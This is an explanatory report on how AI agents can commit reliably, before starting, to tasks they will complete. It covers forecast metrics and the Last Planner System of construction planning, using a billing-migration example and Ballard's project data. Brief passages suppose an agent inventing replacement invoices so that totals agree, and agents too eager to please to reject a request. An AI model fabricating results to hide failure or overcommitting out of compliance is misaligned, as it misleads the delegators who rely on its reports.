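# Getting AI agents to say reliably, before they start, which tasks they will complete

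## What is a feasibility commitment, and how is its reliability measured?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. A delegator is a person or another agent that gives an agent part of a larger job and relies on the result. A feasibility commitment is the agent's statement, before it starts, that it will complete a defined task. The delegator plans around that statement and later checks it. If the agent cannot commit, it should name the blocker, which is the missing input, permission, tool, decision or earlier piece of work without which nobody can finish the task.

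For example, a company might want to move its billing records to a new database. The delegator splits the job into ten subtasks for an agent. These include exporting the customer table, matching old fields to new ones, converting currency amounts, copying five years of invoices, rebuilding the monthly reports, and comparing row counts between the two systems. The final subtask is to point the live payment service at the new database. Before the agent starts, the delegator wants to know which subtasks will get done and what is blocking the others.

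### Feasibility, ability, forecast, commitment

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines feasibility as whether a task's requirements and the available environment support a proper completion. A task is infeasible, even for a stronger model, if a prerequisite is missing or if its requirements contradict each other or leave too much open. For example, if the old system deleted its early invoices long ago, no agent or person can copy five years of them. The paper's own example is a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

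Ability depends on the agent as well as the task. Converting the currency amounts is feasible, but a particular agent may get the rounding wrong. Chen and colleagues treat actual success as a function of the task, the model and the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model), so changing the harness can change the result even if the model stays the same. An agent may also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so ability is a rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore run each task several times and take the share of successes.

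The pre-execution forecast is the probability of success that the agent states before it starts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write it as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", and make it conditional on the information available at that moment. Before the work, this information is the task description and whatever the agent can read without changing anything. After the work, it includes the result, and the question becomes a different one. Because an infeasible task cannot properly succeed, the forecast mixes two quantities:

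P(success) = P(feasible) × P(success if feasible)

Delegators have good reason to ask an agent for blockers as well as a probability of success, because the probability alone doesn't show how to improve the odds. For example, an agent might have a 45% chance of completing each of two billing subtasks. For the invoices, there may be an even chance that an archive still exists and a 90% chance of copying it if it does. The monthly reports may be certainly feasible, but of a kind that this agent gets right 45% of the time. One phone call may establish whether the archive exists, while the reports need a stronger agent or a person.

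A commitment is an act, and Chen and colleagues separate the agent's choice to commit or defer from its stated belief about whether it can complete the task, because the two can disagree. For example, an agent may recognise that records are missing and carry on anyway. An agent may also sensibly commit to one task and decline another when it gives both a 72% chance of success, if failure on the second would do far more damage.

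A commitment can be sound when the agent makes it and still fail, because the decisive evidence sometimes turns up only during the work. For example, an archive may list every invoice, but half of the files prove unreadable when the agent opens them. A single failed commitment is therefore weak evidence about an agent's reliability, and the measures below all cover many tasks.

### Why a delegator asks before the work starts

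An attempt costs money and takes time. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, add the opportunity cost, and conclude that where failure is expensive, one must know when not to act. The delegator must also make some choices before work starts. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe a delegator that drafts several ways to split a job and matches each to the available agents. It then collects estimates of success rate, cost and duration and uses them to choose a draft, so wrong estimates can lead to a wrong choice. It keeps the other drafts in reserve.

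Small errors in an agent's forecasts also compound when a plan depends on several subtasks. If the migration needs all ten subtasks, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the agent states 90% for each but succeeds only half the time, the probability is about one in a thousand. Neither figure is exact, because real failures cluster, as when one missing password makes four subtasks fail together.

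The third reason is that failed work may look finished. A software patch can read well and leave the fault in place. An agent that cannot find the missing invoices might invent replacements that make the totals agree. Discovering this afterwards is harder than being told at the start that the invoices are missing.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent's tendency to please and to follow instructions could make it reluctant to challenge or reject a request. They want negotiation before commitment, and they point to the older Contract Net Protocol, in which one agent announces a task and others bid for it according to their capabilities. Such a bid is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of its own capabilities.

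Research on this self-knowledge in language models started with questions rather than tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, their chance of answering a question correctly. They called this P(IK), for "probability that I know". In 2025 and 2026, Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to whole tasks with many tool calls and found the agents overconfident. Construction planners have dealt with the practical side of this problem since the early 1990s by screening tasks for constraints, their word for blockers, and measuring the percentage of promises kept, which they call percent plan complete.

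### Measuring the forecasts

Suppose the agent states 90% for each of the ten billing subtasks, and five succeed.

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, which here is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a gap this large. An agent with an independent 90% chance on each subtask would complete five or fewer in about one in 600 such jobs. Seven successes would have been much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because the same agent would complete seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

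Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recall a strict definition from weather forecasting: for every value t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. To get a single number, Rabanser and colleagues sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute difference between mean forecast and success rate in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks. The billing agent's forecasts all fall in one bin, so its calibration error is also 0.40. Overconfidence and calibration error differ when forecasts are too high in some bins and too low in others, because these errors cancel in the overconfidence measure. An agent that states 90% on five subtasks that fail and 10% on five that succeed has an overconfidence of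 zero and a calibration error of 0.90.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting one half. Here there are 25 pairs and all of them are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit and would yield 0.)

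The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If an agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on every task and completes half of them, each success contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a mean of 0.41. Published figures may use different definitions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both possible outcomes and would have reported 0.82, while Rabanser and colleagues subtract the modern score from 1 and would report 0.59.

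Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. A line of algebra shows why this one works. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score. No choice of p can remove the second term. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.25, which sum to the 0.41 above.

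The table sets this agent beside three others. Each attempts ten subtasks and completes five.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five (four succeed), 20% on five (one succeeds) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the five that succeed, 85% on the five that fail | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

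The constant 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The delegator can expect five completed subtasks but can't tell which five to hand over. Brier noted that, for rain forecasts, good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that the forecasts are useful, and that the most useful ones tend to be near 0% or 100%.

The agent that states 95% and 85% gives numbers that are far too high, but they sort the subtasks perfectly, and AUROC measures only the sorting. A delegator with a record of past jobs can correct for the high numbers by treating only forecasts above 90% as a yes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends a similar fix, choosing a threshold from data, for a family of classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but whose ranking is usually right. No threshold can separate the subtasks if the agent always states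 50%. Discrimination is therefore harder for a delegator to add than calibration, although perfect sorting of ten subtasks would be weak evidence that an agent has it.

A Brier score also needs a baseline. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, against 0.095 for the actual forecaster. Similarly, an agent can score well just because its tasks are easy. If nine in ten succeed, an agent that always predicts 90% scores 0.09, even though its forecasts don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't.

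### From forecast to commitment

A forecast becomes a decision once the stakes are known. Let b be the delegator's gain if the agent succeeds and c the loss if it fails, both measured against what happens if the agent declines. With success probability p, accepting the task is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is positive exactly when

p > c / (b + c)

Comparing row counts between the two databases might save $100 of staff time if it works and waste $25 if it does not, so it is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 25/125, or 0.20. Pointing the payment service at the new database might gain $500, but a failure costs $1,500 in refunds and repairs, so its threshold is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. An agent that states a 90% chance of success gets both subtasks. If its true rate is 50%, the row counts still earn $37.50 on average, but the payment switch loses $500 instead of gaining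 the $300 implied by the 90% forecast. Overconfidence does harm when the stated chance is above a task's threshold and the true rate is below it, as with the payment switch but not the row counts.

The fixed baseline is easy to get wrong. Elkan points out this mistake in a widely used loan dataset, which records the missed profit as a cost of rejecting a good customer, even though rejecting a customer leaves the bank's money unchanged. A delegator who counts the $500 both as a gain from accepting and as a loss from declining would set the payment threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.75. The loss c should also include the losses from later subtasks that sit idle or build on a bad result, which raises the threshold for early subtasks.

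Medicine uses the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), or H/(B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. The model also lets the decision-maker weigh harm more heavily than benefit. If a delegator minds losing a dollar twice as much as failing to gain one, c doubles and the payment threshold rises to about 0.86.

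Kalai and colleagues apply this rule in reverse to tests of language models. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, then awarding one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Without a deduction, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Likewise, an agent scored only on completed tasks has no reason to decline any. Stating the threshold matters for commitments too, because "I will complete this" could otherwise mean 60% confidence from one agent and 95% from another.

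Suppose all ten subtasks had the same stakes as the payment switch, and so the same threshold of 0.75. The agent that gives every subtask a 90% chance commits to all ten, keeps half its promises and costs the delegator $5,000. The agent that gives every subtask 50% commits to nothing, so it breaks no promises but delivers no work. The agent that gives some subtasks 80% and the rest 20% commits to five and completes four, for a net gain of $500. It also declines one subtask that it would have completed, which forgoes $500. The share of promises kept doesn't include that loss, so a delegator who tracks kept promises also has to count needless refusals.

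## How does construction planning decide which tasks to promise?

Many construction projects decide which tasks to promise through a weekly routine called the Last Planner System, in which the people who direct the crews promise only tasks they have checked that they can do. Glenn Ballard, a construction researcher and consultant, began developing it in 1992 with his business partner Gregory Howell. Ballard's doctoral thesis, *The Last Planner System of Production Control* (2000), describes the method and its early history. *2020 Current Process Benchmark for the Last Planner System of Project Planning and Control* (Ballard and Tommelein, 2021) updates the method and turns it into a specification that any way of planning a project should meet.

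Ballard started from the finding that crews were completing only about half of the tasks their foremen gave them at the start of the week. He suspected that many of these tasks were poor choices, because foremen had no rules for deciding what to include in the weekly plan.

### Should, can, will, did

Building projects are planned in layers. A master schedule sets the milestones, a phase schedule breaks up the work between two milestones, and further plans add detail until a person or group decides what physical work a particular crew will do tomorrow. Ballard calls that person or group the last planner, because their plan directs work rather than more planning. The last planner is usually a foreman on a North American site, an engineer on many South American projects, and the leader of a team of designers in a design office.

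The method keeps four separate lists. SHOULD is the work scheduled for the coming week, such as closing the walls of an examination room in a new clinic. CAN is the work that has everything it needs in place, so the walls are not on this list if the inspector has not seen the pipes inside them. WILL is the work the last planner commits to, and DID is the work the crew has finished by the end of the week.

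Ballard complains that managers ordinarily judge foremen as if the work that SHOULD be done and the work that CAN be done were always the same. A foreman who must say what the crew will do next week answers "whatever is on the schedule". Ballard and Tommelein say the question is traditionally put as "You're going to start the walls in the basement three weeks from now, right?", and that "no" is not an acceptable answer. The foreman would say yes whether or not the drawings had arrived, so the site manager can't learn from the answer whether the work can start.

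For this reason the last planner may refuse a task, but only if it is unclear, out of sequence, not ready, or too large for the crew. Macomber and Howell (2003), in *Linguistic Action*, report that newcomers find this rule surprising and sometimes objectionable, either because they expect refusals to wreck the schedule or because they dislike losing authority. On authority, Ballard and Tommelein answer that the main contractor still decides which tasks to make ready and in what order. Foremen choose only among ready tasks, and they must assign their crews first to critical ones, meaning those whose delay would push back a milestone. If a crew can't cover all its critical tasks, the problem goes up to whoever can change the wider plan.

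The worry about the schedule is harder to dismiss, because an overcautious foreman could slow a project down. Requiring the foreman to give a reason helps. If the foreman says, "We can't close the walls because nobody has inspected the pipes," the site manager can check whether that's true and call the inspector.

### Four tests of a task

A task may enter the weekly work plan only if it is well defined, in the right sequence, of the right size, and sound.

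A well-defined task is specific enough that the crew can collect the right materials, other trades can plan around it, and anyone can tell at the end of the week whether it is finished. "Fix plasterboard to both sides of the walls in rooms 4 to 7 by Thursday evening" meets this test. "Carry on with the walls" does not, because a foreman could count almost any amount of work as carrying on, and the later scoring would mean little.

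The sequence test excludes work that a crew could do now but that would make later work harder. Ballard and Tommelein describe crews who hang pipes from temporary wire before the permanent supports arrive, because the hung pipes count as progress and earn a payment. The supports are then harder to install. In the billing migration, an agent could probably point the payment service at the new database before anyone had compared the row counts. A forecast might correctly give this task a high chance of success, but it would still be the wrong task to promise.

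Size concerns whether the planned work fits the crew's capacity. If a crew has 200 labour hours in the week and the foreman plans tasks that take 200 hours on average, the crew will run out of time in about half of all weeks. Ballard and Tommelein advise giving crews less work than they could finish if every task took its average time. If the planned tasks take 160 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20, then 200 hours will be enough in about 98% of weeks, assuming a normal distribution. (Ballard and Tommelein equate two standard deviations with 95%, but that figure also excludes unusually fast weeks, in which the crew still finishes.) The crew can use spare hours for training, studying earlier failures, or doing further tasks that are ready.

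Soundness means that the materials are on hand, the design is complete, and other crews have finished the work the task depends on. It is the closest of the four tests to feasibility as Chen and colleagues define it for agents, whereas size depends on who does the work. In Ballard's version, a task can pass even if the foreman still has to move materials across the site or agree with another trade on who uses the corridor, because the foreman can do both during the week of the work. Ballard and Tommelein also allow "reasonable bets", for example that a dependable supplier will deliver on time, so a sound task can still fail.

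### Finding and removing constraints

Applying these tests on Friday to Monday's work protects the crew from bad tasks but may leave too few good ones. In most cases, missing materials were the main reason tasks failed, and a foreman who learns on Friday that the door frames haven't arrived can only leave their installation out of the plan. Ballard ran into this problem early and added an earlier stage, called lookahead planning, to make tasks ready before their week comes.

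The lookahead plan lists the tasks due in the next 3 to 12 weeks. Ballard and Tommelein set its length by the constraint that takes longest to remove, counting the time needed to solve a problem with a delivery or a drawing but not the time needed to manufacture an item. Items with lead times longer than this window belong in a higher-level schedule, where somebody can order them months ahead.

When a task enters the window, planners split it into pieces small enough to assign to one crew and check each piece for constraints. A sample form in Ballard's thesis has columns for contract, design, submittals (product details that the designers must approve), materials, prerequisite work, space, equipment, labour, and anything else, such as permits or inspections. One row is for the formwork of some small interior walls, due on 9 February 1998. Seven of its nine columns are clear. The two constraints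 left to chase are question number 68 to the designers, in the design column, and "rebar" (steel reinforcement), in the prerequisite work column.

Ballard and Tommelein suggest that planners using a six-week window start on information and materials six weeks ahead, because those constraints usually take longest to remove. By the end of the fourth week before the work, the planners provisionally select the tasks. A week later they work out in detail how the crew will do each one, which tends to reveal further needs, such as a particular skill or machine. They check labour, equipment and permits two weeks ahead, and the last planners commit to tasks in the final week. Removing a constraint too early can also cause problems, since materials that arrive a month before anyone needs them take up space and get in the way.

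Three rules decide whether a task moves forward:

- It stays in the master schedule unless somebody knows that the crew should not or cannot do it on the planned date.
- It stays in the lookahead plan only if the planner is confident of making it ready in time.
- It becomes available for the weekly plan only once all its constraints are gone.

Planners need stronger grounds for keeping a task on the schedule as its date approaches. A year ahead, they keep the task unless there is evidence against it, but by the week before, they need evidence in its favour. If they lose confidence in the task at any point in between, they move it to a later date.

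Tasks that pass go into a backlog of ready work, and in Ballard's diagram of the process, planners keep about two weeks' worth. Ballard argues that some buffer is necessary as long as deliveries and durations vary, and that planners can shrink it as they reduce the variation. He concedes that keeping a buffer is in tension with Toyota's efforts to eliminate stock, which inspired the method. Each foreman draws two sets of tasks from the backlog. Plan A contains the promises that other crews rely on, and Plan B contains fallback tasks in case something in Plan A fails or the crew finishes early. Plan B tasks have to pass the same tests, and neighbouring crews need to know about them too, or two crews may turn up in the same room.

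At the end of the week the team records a reason for every broken promise. Ballard's examples include wrong information (a drawing listed as ready was not), too much work in the plan, a clash over shared equipment, a change of priorities, and a design error that surfaced only during the work. The recorded reason is only a starting point for finding the underlying cause. Ballard and Tommelein trace an imaginary case in which a drawing contains an error because the people drawing it were rushing, and they were rushing because a supplier's slow data had made the drawing late. Their remedy is to bring suppliers into the planning, since telling people to draw more carefully would not have fixed the cause.

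### Seven things that must all be in place

Koskela (1999), in *Management of Production in Construction*, gives the arithmetic behind all this screening. He lists seven preconditions for a construction task: the design, components and materials, workers, equipment, space, connecting work by others, and external conditions such as the weather. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of going wrong in a given week. If they are independent, the chance that none does is

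0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

Even when each of the seven items is in place 95% of the time, about three tasks in ten lack at least one. For all seven to be in place 95% of the time, each would have to be in place about 99.3% of the time. Checking the items before promising is usually easier than making each one that reliable. If a foreman has confirmed five of them, and only the weather and the crew's health remain uncertain, the chance that all seven will be in place is 0.95², or about 90%. In the formula for P(success) given earlier, this screening raises the first factor, P(feasible), but does not change the crew's skill.

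Koskela credits the multiplication to Hopp and Spearman's work on factories and compares the 70% with observations that crews often completed less than 60% of their weekly tasks. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the 5% is an assumption and tasks also fail for reasons outside the seven, such as a plan with too much in it. Koskela also notes that crews routinely start or carry on despite missing preconditions, which leads to lower productivity, more accidents and poorer quality. He recommends the "complete kit" rule, which is not to start until everything required to finish is available.

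He assumes that the seven preconditions are independent, but on a real site they often aren't. A storm can delay a delivery, keep workers at home and flood the room where they were going to work. If each precondition still fails 5% of the time but the failures tend to coincide, they hold up fewer tasks. If all seven always fail together, the chance that all seven are met is 95%. If no two ever fail in the same week, the chance is 1 − 7 × 0.05, or 65%. Assuming independence gives 70%, which is close to the worst case.

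For something in between, suppose that in 3% of weeks a storm knocks out all seven. For each to fail 5% of the time overall, it must fail in about 2.1% of the other weeks. If those failures are independent, the chance that everything is in place is

0.97 × 0.979⁷ ≈ 0.84

If failures are independent, a missing delivery leaves the chance that the workers are also missing at 5%. When the model includes the storm, which makes the failures correlated, that chance rises to about 61%, so a planner who finds one item missing has reason to check the others again.

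Correlation between tasks makes the number that are ready vary more from week to week, but doesn't change the average. If ten tasks each have a 70% chance of being ready, an average of seven will be ready each week. If the tasks are independent, the number is close to seven in most weeks, and all ten are ready only about 3% of the time. If all ten depend on the same delivery, and nothing else is in doubt, the crew has ten ready tasks in 70% of weeks and none in the other 30%. A single week with no ready tasks is then weak evidence of poor planning, and chasing that delivery helps more than any amount of checking elsewhere.

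### Three measures of the plan

Percent plan complete (PPC) is the number of promised tasks that a crew completed in a period divided by the number it promised at the start. Unfinished tasks get no partial credit. A wall that is 90% finished counts as zero because the painters who need it on Monday can't start. Ballard and Tommelein also oppose partial credit because it encourages crews to begin tasks out of sequence.

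PPC covers only promised tasks. Two other measures assess the lookahead planning that comes before the promises, by comparing an earlier plan for a given week with the work plan the foreman commits to. Tasks anticipated is the share of tasks in the work plan that were already in the earlier plan. Tasks made ready is the share of tasks in the earlier plan that made it into the work plan. In Ballard and Tommelein's example, the earlier plan lists A, B, C, D and E, and the work plan lists A, B, E and F. Three tasks appear in both, so tasks anticipated is 3/4, or 75%, and tasks made ready is 3/5, or 60%.

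Here is an invented week at the clinic. The foreman promises ten tasks, and the lookahead plan made one week earlier had listed twelve.

| Tasks | In the earlier lookahead plan | In the weekly work plan | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard in six rooms | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two door frames | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Repair of a leak | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One room left over from last week | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four ceilings awaiting inspection | 4 | 0 | 0 |
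| Total | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The three results are

PPC = 7/10 = 70%

Tasks anticipated = 8/10 = 80%

Tasks made ready = 8/12 ≈ 67%

The door frames and the leftover room are broken promises, and the foreman should find out why. The leftover room was also missing from the earlier plan, as was the leak. Nobody could have foreseen the leak, but rooms overrun often enough to plan for. The ceilings are a matter for whoever was supposed to book the inspector.

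These figures depend on applying the soundness test honestly. If the foreman had put the four ceilings into the plan anyway and the crew had, predictably, not done them, PPC would have fallen to 7/14, or 50%, but tasks made ready would have risen to 12/12. This is because tasks made ready counts tasks that reach the weekly plan, whether or not they are free of constraints. It also falls when the foreman leaves out a ready task for lack of time. It is therefore best read alongside PPC and the list of reasons.

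Researchers have not settled how far ahead to apply the two lookahead measures. Ballard and Tommelein suggest measuring two weeks ahead once the one-week figures approach 100%, and say they know of nobody who has measured more than one week ahead. However, Ballard's thesis mentions an early comparison of the same kind as tasks anticipated, in which plans made two weeks ahead contained about half of the eventual tasks and plans made three weeks ahead contained about 40%.

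None of the three shows whether a crew is working on the right things. A team can keep every promise and still fall behind schedule if it promises too little or chooses easy tasks over critical ones. Ballard and Tommelein therefore add a measure called commitment level, the share of the tasks the schedule requires that week that the last planners actually promise. If the schedule required five tasks at the clinic that week and the last planners promised all but the ceiling, the commitment level would be 4/5, or 80%. This partly addresses needless refusals, because declining required work lowers the figure, but justified refusals, like that of the ceiling, lower it too.

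### What makes a promise reliable

The Last Planner System began as a way to improve the quality of weekly assignments. Its developers later came to see each assignment as a promise to the crews who will build on the result, using a theory from Fernando Flores. In his 1982 Berkeley dissertation, Flores defined the work of business as "making and keeping commitments". He drew on the philosophers John Austin and John Searle, who had studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising by saying "I promise". Flores and the computer scientist Terry Winograd developed the idea in a 1986 book. Winograd (1986) credits the approach to Flores and his colleagues, and *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes The Coordinator, a communication tool built on it.

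Macomber and Howell adapt Flores's list of basic speech acts to building sites. "We are making good progress" is an assessment, an opinion that may or may not have a basis. "All tasks were completed as promised" is an assertion, and the speaker should be ready to show evidence for it. "You can have the crane at noon" is a promise, because it commits the speaker to provide something specific by a specific time. An AI agent's statement that it has a 90% chance of success is an assessment, not a promise.

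A promise comes out of a conversation between a customer, who makes a request, and a performer, who may accept it. On a site, the customer is often the next crew, and the two may work for the same firm. They first agree on the conditions of satisfaction, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Commitments to Manage Across Units* describes as the specific terms, such as cost, timing and quality, that the customer needs met. Ballard and Tommelein advise the performer to repeat the request back and ask why the customer wants it, because people often ask for more than they need. For example, a crew may request a whole package of documents when it needs only one question answered to start.

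The customer and the performer then negotiate. Ballard and Tommelein recognise two basic answers to a legitimate request, "yes" and "yes, if". The second tells the customer which constraint somebody has to remove, as in "yes, if I get the soils report in time". If nobody can remove it, the performer may offer a later day or part of the work. If that doesn't help either, the two agree to stop trying. Ballard and Tommelein don't list a plain "no" among the basic answers, but they insist that performers be free to say it, because a person who cannot refuse a request cannot promise anything either. They call this a huge change from the usual culture of building sites and say it needs persistent coaching.

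Before saying yes, the performer should be able to make five statements truthfully, according to Macomber and Howell:

- I am competent to do this, or can get help from someone who is.
- I have estimated how many hours of work it will take.
- I have those hours and will set them aside.
- I have no private reservations that conflict with the promise.
- I will take responsibility for any mess if it goes wrong.

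The unusual item is the one about private reservations, which excludes a foreman who says yes while thinking that the steel will never arrive. Chen and colleagues separate what an agent believes about a task from its choice to commit, and they observe the same gap.

When the work is finished, the performer declares it complete, and the customer either accepts it or explains what is missing. If the performer loses confidence along the way, Ballard and Tommelein want that person to say so at once rather than keep quiet in the hope that another crew will admit to a problem first. Crews are tempted to wait because, if two are running late, the first to admit it takes the blame for the delay and the other gains a few days unnoticed. Early notice doesn't improve the PPC score, because the team counts completions against the plan as it stood at the start of the week, but it does give the next crew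 time to switch to its Plan B.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than the evidence for screening tasks. *Social Construction*, a paper on why the Last Planner System works, argues that people keep promises more reliably when they make them in public, because they care about their reputation. The argument is based on conceptual analysis and its authors' experience. Klous (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that workshops on Flores's approach made teams' commitments more reliable. Such training usually changes several habits at once, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

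The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticizes the theory in *Do Categories Have Politics* (1993), arguing that computer systems founded on speech-act theory bring with them "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who use them. A public record of who promised what could serve that purpose on a building site. Ballard and Tommelein warn against using the record of broken promises to blame and shame. They write that people who fear punishment will not voice their concerns or help to find causes. A foreman who fears punishment goes back to agreeing to everything on the schedule.

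## What do construction records show about promises kept?

Before construction companies adopted the Last Planner System, their crews typically completed about half of the tasks planned for each week. Many adopters have since reached 65% to 70%, and a few projects have averaged 85% or more. The records are detailed, but they come mostly from companies that chose the method, and often from the consultants who taught it.

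### Where the 54% comes from

People often quote the baseline as 54%. *Weekly Percent Planned Complete (PPC) and Project Performance*, a blog post for contractors, credits the number to Gregory Howell, who described an analysis of 400 weekly work plans. *Lean construction boosts productivity*, a trade-press article, dates the start of Howell and Ballard's investigation to the late 1980s and gives the result as "only about half" on a typical US project. Ballard's thesis also gives "about half", with a common range of 35% to 65% up to 1997.

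The range is safer to use than the single number. If each of the 400 plans held ten tasks, chance would change the result by only a percentage point or two, but the choice of projects could change it much more. Plans from forty contractors would be much better evidence about the industry than the same number from two.

If 54% of planned tasks are finished, a site manager who treats every one as certain to be finished is overconfident by 0.46 on the measure used for AI agents. This doesn't show that the foremen were overconfident, because they stated no probabilities and many were passing on a schedule they had no real chance to refuse.

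### Does PPC rise after the system is introduced?

Ballard reports that early adopters generally raised their PPC from around 50% to between 65% and 70%. In his thesis, he then follows five more cases to see whether better screening could raise PPC further. The table totals the weekly counts for four of them (two-weekly for the theatre).

| Case | Period | Tasks promised | Tasks completed | PPC | Lowest and highest |
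|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford laboratory | Dec 1997 to Mar 1998 | 211 | 131 | 62% | 44% and 86% |
| Dallas theatre, design only | Jul to Nov 1998 | 531 | 303 | 57% | 46% and 71% |
| Pacific Contracting, a roofing and cladding firm | Jan to Oct 1999 | 271 | 206 | 76% | 25% and 100% |
| Rice University renovation | Jan to Aug 1999 | 1,925 | 1,632 | 85% | 51% and 94% |

The fifth case, an earthquake retrofit for the biotechnology company Zeneca in 1999, had four consecutive weeks at 100%.

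Later cases had higher PPC than earlier ones, but PPC did not always rise within a project. At Stanford it fell from 69% over the first six weeks to 57% over the last five. The project ran through the wettest season on record in the San Francisco area, but even without the tasks that failed because of rain, PPC fell from 73% to 64%. Ballard's own average for the project is 71% because he counts the 18 rained-off tasks as completed.

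Rice University's project is a better example of improvement. Percent plan complete (PPC) was 51% in the first week. It averaged 73% over the first four weeks and 88% over the last four. The university let its main contractor negotiate with subcontractors instead of taking the lowest bids, and everyone except the architect took part in the planning. The project manager fined people a six-pack of beer for saying "I hope" or "hopefully" when they promised work. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from screening tasks.

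The largest before-and-after record comes from a $1.2 billion refinery project in the mid-1990s. Ballard and Howell (2018), in *Improving Work Flow Reliability on Projects*, report that all ten subcontractors improved their PPC after adopting the system, by 30% to 90% of their starting level, with a median of 50%. In their detailed example, a firm installing electrical power distribution went from 60% to about 87%, which they count as a 45% rise. The firm with the 90% gain must have started at about 53% or below, since PPC can't exceed 100%.

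Some improvement was likely even without the programme, because the refinery was well behind schedule when the programme began, and projects that get help at their worst point tend to recover somewhat anyway. However, the electrical firm's PPC jumped in its seventh week and then stayed high, which looks more like the effect of a new rule than a slow recovery. Luck is also unlikely to explain improvement at all ten firms, although their results are not independent because the firms shared a client, a construction manager and a crisis.

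Results in ordinary use can be less impressive. *Last Planner® System Implementation Health Check* (Power, Sinnott and colleagues, 2021) examined four projects at one engineering consultancy where the system had received poor feedback. Over 24 weeks, PPC mostly stayed between 60% and 80%, sometimes dropping below 50% or rising above 90%. Because the researchers chose these projects for their complaints, the figures probably understate what the company usually achieved. Ballard's later cases are probably better than an average adopter can expect.

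Ballard took part in all five of his cases as a consultant, and three were projects of the same contractor, which had helped found his institute. He argues that improving plans on even one project is enough to show the system can work. That is fair, but it doesn't show how often the system works or how much it improves plans.

He also acknowledges that people can mark an assignment such as producing "as many piping drawings as you can" as complete whatever happens, and that a researcher can't prevent them from ticking off unfinished work. Some of any rise in PPC may therefore come from easier definitions of "done". As a defence, he suggests persuading the people doing the marking that PPC measures the system and not the individual, but he immediately adds that this isn't quite true.

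### Why promised tasks fail

Projects use different lists of reasons, so comparing them takes some judgement. The table groups the reasons recorded in four of Ballard's cases. The first column of reasons covers things a planner could in principle have checked before promising, and the second covers the team's own planning and its estimates of time and labour.

| Case | Missing input or earlier work | Own plan, time or labour | Weather, changes and other |
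|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford laboratory (58 reasons) | 59%: earlier work 14, design 8, approvals 6, space 3, equipment 2, materials 1 | 3%: labour 2 | 38%: rain 18, other 4 |
| Dallas theatre (222 reasons) | 38%: earlier work 68, decisions 17 | 48%: too little time 62, conflicting demands 42, resources 3 | 14%: new priorities 15, late start 8, other 7 |
| Pacific Contracting (68 reasons) | 41%: subcontractors 11, earlier work 6, engineering 6, materials 4, equipment 1 | 32%: "plan" 22 | 26%: own crew 8, client 6, weather 4 |
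| Zeneca retrofit (fewer than 20 reasons) | 54%: earlier work 32%, design 11%, space 11% | 28%: task not defined 16%, wrong week 6%, labour 6% | 18%: task put off 6%, theft 6%, installation error 6% |

In the three cases with full counts, 348 reasons were recorded for broken promises. Of these, 147 (42%) were missing inputs and 131 (38%) were problems with the team's own plan, time or labour. Most of these came from the theatre, where the designers ran out of time far more often than the builders did.

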